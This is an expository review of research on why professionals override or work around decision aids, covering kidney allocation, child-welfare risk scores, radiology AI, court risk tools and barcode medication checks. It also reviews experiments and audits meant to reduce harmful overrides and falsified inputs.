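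The working group's proposals would keep a fast route for kidneys at risk of going unused but restrict its use. In January 2026 OPTN discussed letting several centres consider a kidney on this route at the same time. If 20 centres each needed an hour to decide, this would take one hour instead of 20. The kidney would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepted it, so nobody would lose their place. By April, OPTN reported, the group had written criteria for which kidneys qualify and a standard definition of an offer that requires an electronic record.

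Skipping seems to have become less common. Becker's Hospital Review gives a rate of 15.2% across six types of organ in June 2025, compared with 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024. *Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards* reported in early 2026 that, according to federal data, skipping had fallen by more than half in recent months. Patient groups think some of the response goes too far. In a letter to the government, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs and that officials seemed to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee.

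Closer scrutiny could reduce the recorded number of skipped patients more than the actual number. Yu and colleagues explain that in one kind of open offer, centres have to enter ordinary refusals for the patients ahead of the recipient, and the data don't distinguish these from real refusals. Organizations under pressure to improve their figures could use such offers more often. An electronic record of every offer would let auditors check whether a centre that appears to have refused a kidney ever had the chance to accept it.

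## What professionals say about why they work around decision aids

Records of loans and transplants show what people did but rarely why. Researchers who interview professionals and watch them at work can ask about motives and notice practices that databases don't record. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that such fieldwork is necessary because organizational pressure, lack of time and scarce resources shape how people use decision aids, and most experiments leave these factors out.

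Field studies usually cover a few dozen people who have agreed to take part, so they cannot show how common a practice is. Participants may also flatter themselves or misremember. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine call workers and four supervisors at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. One worker said the risk score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers watched the same worker switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

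### Facts the score leaves out

Allegheny's call workers had often gone against wrong scores during the software fault, and researchers suspected that they were checking the scores against other information. Kawakami and colleagues saw them do this. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the record included the child's father, but the workers knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative on whom the tool had no data.

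Workers also thought about why someone was calling. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. Since 2018 the tool has used the allegation, but only as a broad category such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict".

The jailed father is a good example of private information, because anyone can check where he is. A caller's motive is much harder to judge, and a child whose parents are fighting over custody may also be in danger. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes another worker, who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of a particular parent, but it takes data to show whether old convictions predict harm in general. Kawakami and colleagues observed only 21 recommendations and decisions that involved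 the score, far too few to show whether the workers' reasoning made those choices more accurate.

### Guessing the formula

The county told workers little about how the tool worked because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs. Workers tried to figure it out anyway. Some bet with each other on what a family's score would be. Others calculated the score with and without a particular relative and compared the results.

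Workers' guesses about what affected the score were often right. They correctly believed that repeated reports and very young children raised it. They also believed that larger families scored higher. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it. One worker told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then added new ones to a case and watched the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Such surprises made workers trust the tool less, and one compared using it to religious faith.

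Leaving out a relative to see how the score changes does no harm if the final score includes everyone. But one worker went further and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" in their entries, to keep the score from rising unfairly. A cautious entry may be accurate, but it becomes input manipulation when the worker chooses a category for its effect on the score rather than for what the caller said. A worker who misunderstands the formula may also change the score more than they intended.

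Workers experimented with the tool even though its formula was secret, but the secrecy may have limited how much they could manipulate the scores. In Colombia, poverty scores began to cluster below the cut-off only after the government had explained the formula to local officials. Allegheny's workers wanted to know more about their tool, and several said this would help them judge when to trust it. Explaining a formula could plausibly help workers both manipulate the scores and judge when to trust them, so a county that explains its formula should also check the data workers enter.

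Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites earlier research on "criteria tinkering", in which court officers adjust their entries in a risk assessment until its output fits their own view of the defendant. A judge may then take a high score as independent support for an officer's concern, even though the score reflects that officer's opinion.

### A second opinion without reasons

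Radiologists have a different problem when an AI system gives a result that they can neither confirm nor explain. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools, and radiologists in each formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. The tool's result differed from their opinion in most of the observed cases.

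| Diagnosis | What radiologists could examine | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed CT scans from many angles | Examined the area again and often changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, past images and medical records | Looked briefly and dismissed the result |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Looked at the same images again and kept their answer |

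The lung radiologists could investigate a mark even though the tool gave no reason for it. They zoomed in, changed the contrast, followed the tissue through neighbouring images and compared the images with older scans. One radiologist rejected one of the tool's three marks in this way and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another was so used to the tool that, when it failed to load, they asked a technician for the results and put the case aside while they waited.

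In the bone-age department, the tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months", while the radiologists and their textbook used whole years. The radiologists could not tell where the extra precision came from, and looking at the same X-ray again did not help. The hospital had not installed an available feature that maps the areas that most influenced each result.

All three departments had welcomed the technology, so a general dislike of machines does not explain the pattern. Lebovitz and colleagues put more weight on whether radiologists had the time and means to investigate a result. The usefulness of the tools could also explain part of the difference. Breast radiologists complained that their tool marked scars and other harmless tissue, so ignoring it may have been sensible. Published tests had found that it detected cancer about as well as radiologists, but the hospital lacked the long-term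 outcome data to tell whether the tool or the radiologist was right when they disagreed.

These tools could not answer questions. A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, which addresses part of the radiologists' complaint. But the experiment with doctors working in dermatology suggested that these reasons may persuade people even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Objections to what the score predicts

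The Allegheny tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, but most call workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A truant 15-year-old from a family with a long history of using public services could get a high score, even though workers did not think missing school put a teenager in immediate danger.

One worker also pointed out that the prediction is partly circular. Only child-protection authorities can remove a child, so investigating a family may itself raise the chance of removal. If two families are equally safe but the authorities watch one more closely, they may find more reasons to intervene in that family, and a model could learn to give closely watched families higher scores.

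A deputy director of the county's human services department had attributed the workers' focus on the immediate allegation partly to a lack of trust in the score. Kawakami and colleagues also found reasons other than lack of trust. Some workers rejected the idea of basing decisions on long-term risk. Others were willing to consider it, as the county intended, but did not know how to combine it with what the caller had told them, so they may need clearer instructions rather than a better model.

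Some workers also thought the tool gave higher scores to poor families and families from racial minorities. Rittenhouse (2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found that it had reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. But GroupLens notes that the workers' decisions were more equal than decisions based only on the scores would have been. The workers may therefore be right about the scores, even though introducing the tool made the county's decisions more equal.

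Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* describes a wider gap between people's beliefs about such tools and the tools' measured effects. The county has an interest in defending its own tool, but the workers can't easily check their impressions either, since each sees only a small share of the cases.

### Expertise under threat

Professionals may resist even an accurate decision aid because it threatens their standing. The researcher Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York and four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), Christin found that some journalists avoided the software that counted their readers, and many judges and prosecutors did not use risk scores. A former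 prosecutor told Christin that the output was "only as good as the input", and that the input was controversial.

Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared the use of predictive software in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. People in both places feared that the software would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by using it slowly or half-heartedly ("foot-dragging") and by obscuring data. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software, while legal professionals could ignore it without consequences.

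LSE Impact Blog's *Book Review* (2020) describes Brayne's fieldwork with the Los Angeles police from 2013 to 2018, which included interviews and rides in patrol cars. It notes that officers tried to resist surveillance by their own managers. The data systems that track suspects can also track officers, so an officer who withholds data may have no opinion about whether a crime forecast is accurate.

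Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technology moves discretion to less visible parts of an organization instead of removing it. This fits what happened at the European bank, where loan officers who could not overrule a score changed its inputs. But comparing police departments with courts cannot show that tighter control causes people to obscure data, because the two differ in many other ways.

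Self-interest is also hard to separate from honest doubt in an interview. "The data are biased" is a more respectable objection than "this could make my job less important", and a person may believe both. The bank's records are better evidence of self-interest, because they show that manipulation was concentrated where it benefited the person doing it. No interview study discussed here compares people whose jobs are at risk with people whose jobs are safe.

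People can ignore a tool for reasons other than distrust. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a tool for predicting reoffending. Judges generally ignored it, and Pruss argues that organizational factors explain this better than aversion to algorithms.

### Who gets the blame

In Allegheny, fear of blame led some people to follow the score. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory investigations, though nobody was sure what rate was acceptable. Some workers and supervisors said that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. As one supervisor put it, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Anyone who overrode a mandatory investigation also had to give their reasons on a form, and people who had used the form to criticize the tool said that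 the replies were mostly explanations of why the score was right.

A call worker who gives in to this pressure does not trust the tool more than before, and the same may be true of many judges. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019) in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. So at least 16% must have regularly decided as the tool recommended without regularly agreeing with its scores.

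Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges use scores selectively. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts. Judges cited scores when doing so helped justify harsh decisions, for example under heavy caseloads or public scrutiny. A score cited only when it supports a decision already made has no effect on the decision's accuracy, but makes it look more objective.

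Court records support this motive more strongly than most of the others, because bail judges changed how often they followed a decision aid just before elections.

Doctors have to consider how patients and courts will see them. One of the lung radiologists asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when "you're still responsible". A doctor who gives up a diagnosis because a machine disagrees may also look less skilled than the machine, and so easier to replace.

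Experiments on jurors suggest that rejecting a machine's advice can be risky too. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the problem than if the AI had also missed it.

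These participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. But if radiologists expect jurors to react the same way, fear of lawsuits should make them reluctant to dismiss a spot that an AI system has marked. The breast radiologists routinely dismissed such spots, so their lack of time and low opinion of the tool seem to have outweighed any such fear.

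### When the safe procedure does not work

Some workarounds have little to do with accuracy, goals, self-interest or blame. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the medicine before giving it. The software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. It checks a decision rather than advising on one, but like a decision aid, it depends on people giving it honest inputs.

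*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* summarizes a study by Koppel and colleagues that documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to the computer cart. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them together. If a nurse scans a copy of one patient's barcode and then walks to the wrong bed, the software approves the medicine and records that the right patient received it.

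Nurses often have practical reasons for working around barcode scanning. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists missing or unusable barcodes, interruptions, poor network connections and systems that don't fit the way nurses work. A nurse whose patient is in pain and has a torn wristband may skip the scan while fully agreeing that scanning prevents errors. The reason also affects whether researchers call something a workaround. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counts skipping the wristband check as one when nurses skip it because of the time it takes.

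Lack of time also affects how professionals use decision aids. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. Taking one extra minute per patient to investigate the AI system's marks would have added more than an hour and a half to their day. But one worker in Allegheny usually relied on the score more when in a hurry.

Observation can test these explanations better than interviews can. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports on disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Each time a nurse gave medicine, observers recorded the circumstances and whether the nurse used a workaround. The researchers could then look for conditions that made workarounds more likely without relying on the nurses' own explanations. A hospital that finds most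 workarounds on wards with faulty scanners should repair the scanners before trying to persuade nurses to trust the system.

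## Trials of ways to reduce false inputs and harmful overrides

A good remedy for harmful overrides would lead operators to override fewer correct outputs without overriding fewer wrong ones. Agreement rates alone can't show whether a remedy does this. Suppose a hospital's aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and operators override it in 30. The hospital tries three measures, and each halves the number of overrides.

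| | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong outputs overridden | Agreement with the aid | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Measure A | 5 | 10 | 85% | 85% |
| Measure B | 10 | 5 | 85% | 75% |
| Measure C | 15 | 0 | 85% | 65% |

Measure A does what the hospital wants. Measure B helps only because operators make fewer overrides of every kind, and the hospital would do even better, at 80%, if it forbade overrides. Measure C makes decisions worse.

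*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a recent experiment, looks most like measure B. Some participants saw only an AI system's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, explanations, or both. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The share of trials in which they rightly followed or rightly overrode the advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. The rise came from people following correct advice more often, and they became no better at telling it from wrong advice. The figures imply that the AI alone was right about 75% of the time.

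### Letting people change the forecast slightly

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (journal version 2018), Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict 20 high school students' scores on a math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose in advance whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students.

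Only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
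| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In both experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors because more of them used the model. The changes themselves did little to improve accuracy. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for those who relied on their own forecasts, 20.3 for those who changed the model's forecasts freely, 18.2 for those who followed the model exactly, and 17.9 for those who changed its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. The last two results were too close to tell apart.

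People chose these methods themselves, so the figures partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

Allowing limited changes is therefore mainly a way to get people to accept a model. An organization that can require people to use the model has less to gain from allowing changes, though the requirement may reduce goodwill. People who had to use the model unchanged in the first round were less satisfied, and only 12% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 30% of those who had been able to alter it.

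People seem to want control over advice from other people as well as from machines. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, letting participants make small changes to forecasts raised the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use the model's from 46% to 69%.

A limit on changes can do harm when the operator has information that the aid lacks. These participants had none. If an aid puts a patient's risk of dying at 20% and the doctor has just learned of an infection that makes it 90%, a 10-point limit lets the doctor raise the estimate only to 30%. Small changes can also do harm near a cut-off, where they can reverse a decision. A bank that let officers improve any rating by one notch would in effect lower its standard by one notch for the customers they favoured.

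Letting people change an algorithm's output may not build trust in every setting. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers who could change an algorithm's final rating of an employee still distrusted it. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback worked better. But managers could keep adjusting the weights until a favourite came out on top, so an employer would need to fix the weights before anyone sees the ratings.

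### Showing how the model works

If people mainly distrust a model because they can't see its reasoning, showing them the reasoning should help as much as giving them control. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested both approaches with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. Everyone saw six facts, such as the temperature and time of day, and knew that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Half the groups also saw graphs of how each fact affected the model's prediction.

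When people could change the prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. The graphs made no significant difference (63.9% chose the model with them and 60.2% without).

| | Average error with graphs | Average error without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 122 | 137 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 106 | 113 |
| Any change allowed | 97 | 103 |

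In every row, errors were slightly smaller with the graphs, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers estimated that reliably detecting an effect this small would take about 1,300 participants. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they started, and may not have studied them.

Unlimited changes gave the smallest errors in the bicycle experiment, though their advantage over limited changes could be due to chance. In the math experiment, limited changes did better. The bicycle comparison also favours unlimited changes, because everyone in that group saw the model's predictions, while people in the other groups who turned the model down did not. Even with unlimited changes, people's average error was larger than the model's stated error of about 80.

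### Showing where the aid is weak

A doctor who knows which outputs are doubtful has a reason to override those and accept the rest. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited 272 Americans to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more for a bonus and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right in 32 of the 40.

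| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after being told the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the fairer comparison is with the randomly assigned group that saw only predictions. Compared with that group, showing confidence raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two more correct decisions in 40 cases.

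Both groups did better because they had about twice the odds of following correct advice as people who saw only predictions, and were less likely to follow wrong advice when the display marked it as doubtful. But they were more likely to follow wrong advice when the display made it look reliable. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the display did this for four of the AI's eight mistakes, so an aid with better warnings could help more and one with worse warnings could do harm.

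People do not always judge well in cases where a machine has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and some of them saw the model's two best answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing the two answers improved their accuracy on questions the model got right, but not significantly on those it got wrong.

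### A field experiment in college admissions

All these participants were doing an unfamiliar task for a small bonus. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied professionals making real decisions. "Uncertainty" in the title means that two equally good models can score the same person differently. The professionals saw only a single score, with no measure of uncertainty.

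Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the predicted chance of admission. Two models of similar accuracy had scored every applicant, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score to display. The officers did not know which model a score came from. The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average.

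Displaying the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The true effect could still be about one percentage point, which would matter to applicants because the university admitted only about 4% of this group.

The experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but treated a gap of a point or two as unimportant. It also can't show whether the officers were right, because admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer. But it suggests that improving a score or its display will change few decisions where professionals hardly respond to the score, and that somebody who falsified an input to gain two points there would benefit little.

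### Feedback on overrides

Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, uses a program that recommends clearance prices to its country managers. A pilot in 2008 raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that although the managers' goal was revenue, they paid too much attention to how soon stock would run out, as they had under the old system.

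Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the program was maximizing, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the program. It then added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret. With both changes, managers of franchised stores followed the program 9.5 percentage points more often than their earlier rate of 46.4%. Revenue also rose, which is better evidence that the changes helped than agreement alone. However, Zara did not introduce the changes at random. The estimates come from comparing how different groups changed over time, so something else that affected one group more than another could explain part of the result.

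Managers at Zara learned how a price was likely to perform, but not how their past overrides had turned out. Organizations seldom know how overrides turn out, but they can find out by ignoring some at random. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer whose buyers rejected more than half of an algorithm's suggestions about which products to drop. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the researchers Kushwaha and Kesavan ignored the buyers' overrides in a random selection of stores and let them stand in others. The overall results appeared to favor the algorithm. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a similar trial with 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocking some of the price changes that managers proposed.

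A retailer with such data could show each buyer which kinds of override tend to beat the algorithm. But to collect the data, it must ignore some good overrides. A shop that wrongly drops a product loses a few sales, but a hospital can't ignore a surgeon's warning to find out whether the surgeon was right.

### Written reasons and the fear of looking dependent

Asking for a written reason makes an override slower and more visible. *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (Meeker, Linder and Fox, 2016) reports a randomized trial in 47 practices. The trial tested software that asked clinicians to justify any antibiotic they prescribed for a diagnosis that did not call for one, and emails that compared clinicians' prescribing with that of their peers. Both measures reduced inappropriate prescribing.

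This is strong evidence that asking for reasons changes what working doctors do. It is weaker evidence about decision aids. An antibiotic for such a diagnosis is usually a mistake, so a general fall in prescribing is welcome, but people should sometimes override an aid that is wrong in one case out of five. Allegheny's call workers, who had to explain their overrides on a form, sometimes followed the score against their own judgment.

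Asking operators for reasons only when they override the aid favours agreement, whether or not the aid is right. An organization could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the operator followed the aid. For overrides, it could ask for the specific fact that the aid lacks, so that "will monitor" would no longer be enough. The time spent giving reasons adds up where overrides are common. A doctor who overrides 40 alerts in a shift and spends 15 seconds on each reason loses ten minutes.

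Making people's choices visible can also push them away from good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate, but they followed it 4.5 percentage points less often because they were concerned about how relying on it would look. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. A hospital that publishes how often each doctor defers to the machine might therefore get more bad overrides.

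### Judging before seeing the output

Operators who record their own judgment first can't simply copy the machine. But a recorded answer may be hard to give up, even when it is wrong.

Both effects seem to appear in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency care. Participants made decisions against a countdown clock, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, and some answered before the AI's recommendation appeared. The published counts imply that they changed only 2 of 31 correct early answers to wrong ones after a wrong recommendation. However, they changed only 15 of 66 wrong early answers to correct ones after a correct recommendation. Participants chose when to answer, so those who answered early may already have been more confident.

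People seem less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. The analysis covered only 27 people and was not planned in advance.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had already made a decision. This benefit did not appear in the paper's own experiment, where the AI explained why its answer was better than the one the participant had already given. These participants relied on wrong advice about as much as those who saw an ordinary explanation without deciding first. Deciding first may not protect people if the AI then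 argues persuasively against their decision.

Whether it helps to have people make their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice probably depends on whether the person or the machine is more accurate. In the first math experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8.2 percentiles on average. Those who forecast without seeing it differed by 18.7 and were less accurate. An independent first reading has more to offer when radiologists know a patient's history that the aid lacks, but a ward that requires two judgments per patient will see fewer patients.

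### Separating data entry from the decision

A doctor could still report dialysis that never took place, even with better displays and written reasons. To guard against this, a hospital can take data entry away from the people who want a particular result, as German transplant centres did after 2012. Germany also introduced inspections and a criminal penalty, so comparing the years before and after can't show how much the change in data entry contributed.

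Separation should work best for facts that have a source outside the department. If the laboratory sends creatinine values straight to the allocation system, no doctor or coordinator has to type them, which also removes copying errors. The dialysis unit could confirm treatments the same way.

Having someone else enter the inputs works less well when they require judgment. A clerk who enters a caller's allegation of neglect did not hear the caller's voice, and a bank clerk who has never met a business owner can't say how good the management is. Leaving the entry to the person who knows most makes use of what only that person knows, but also lets them shade it. The Swiss banks in an earlier study had a second officer review many ratings, and loan officers responded by proposing higher ones. A reviewer who expects exaggeration may then mark down an honest colleague too.

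### Independent audits

An audit compares entries with evidence that the operator does not control. How well it deters false entries depends on how likely it is to catch someone. Suppose a bank audits 2% of applications and an audit exposes half of the false entries it examines. A single false entry then has a 1% chance of discovery, so the penalty would have to be about 100 times the gain to make falsifying unprofitable on average. An officer who falsifies 100 applications has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. Light auditing can therefore catch people who falsify entries often but miss a doctor who lies for one patient.

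Random audits can also be used to estimate how common false data is. If auditors check 500 randomly chosen files and find 25 with false data, the true share is probably between about 3% and 7%, not counting falsehoods that the audit can't detect. Developers could use the audited files to correct a model that has learned from false records. Audits aimed at cases just past a cut-off will usually find more falsification per hour, but they can't give the overall rate.

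The European bank's random checks did not stop its officers from manipulating ratings. An auditor who looks only at the documents in the file may miss a debt that the officer left out, so a credit register or a call to the borrower's other bank would be a better check. At half an hour per file, 500 such audits would take 250 hours.

Staff should also know how audits work and what happens to those who are caught, because students at Paderborn told bigger lies to an algorithm whose rules were hidden. That experiment can't show how much checks reduce lying, because every student could be checked.

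### Logging every attempt

The European bank's hidden archive shows how much a complete log can reveal. Logging takes operators almost no time, but it is less useful against a practised officer who falsifies the first entry.

Because most officers did not know about the archive, their behaviour does not show what would happen if a bank announced that it was logging everything. Some might stop falsifying figures. Others might work out the figures they needed on paper, or test them on an invented customer, and then enter them once. Honest officers might also hesitate to correct a typing error in case a second attempt looked suspicious. It would help to ask for the source of each changed figure and to act only on patterns across many applications.

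A bank could test announced logging by introducing it first at randomly chosen branches. It should judge the result by comparing entries with independent evidence. Counting attempts would be misleading, because officers who know their attempts are being counted have a reason to make fewer, whether or not they have become more honest.
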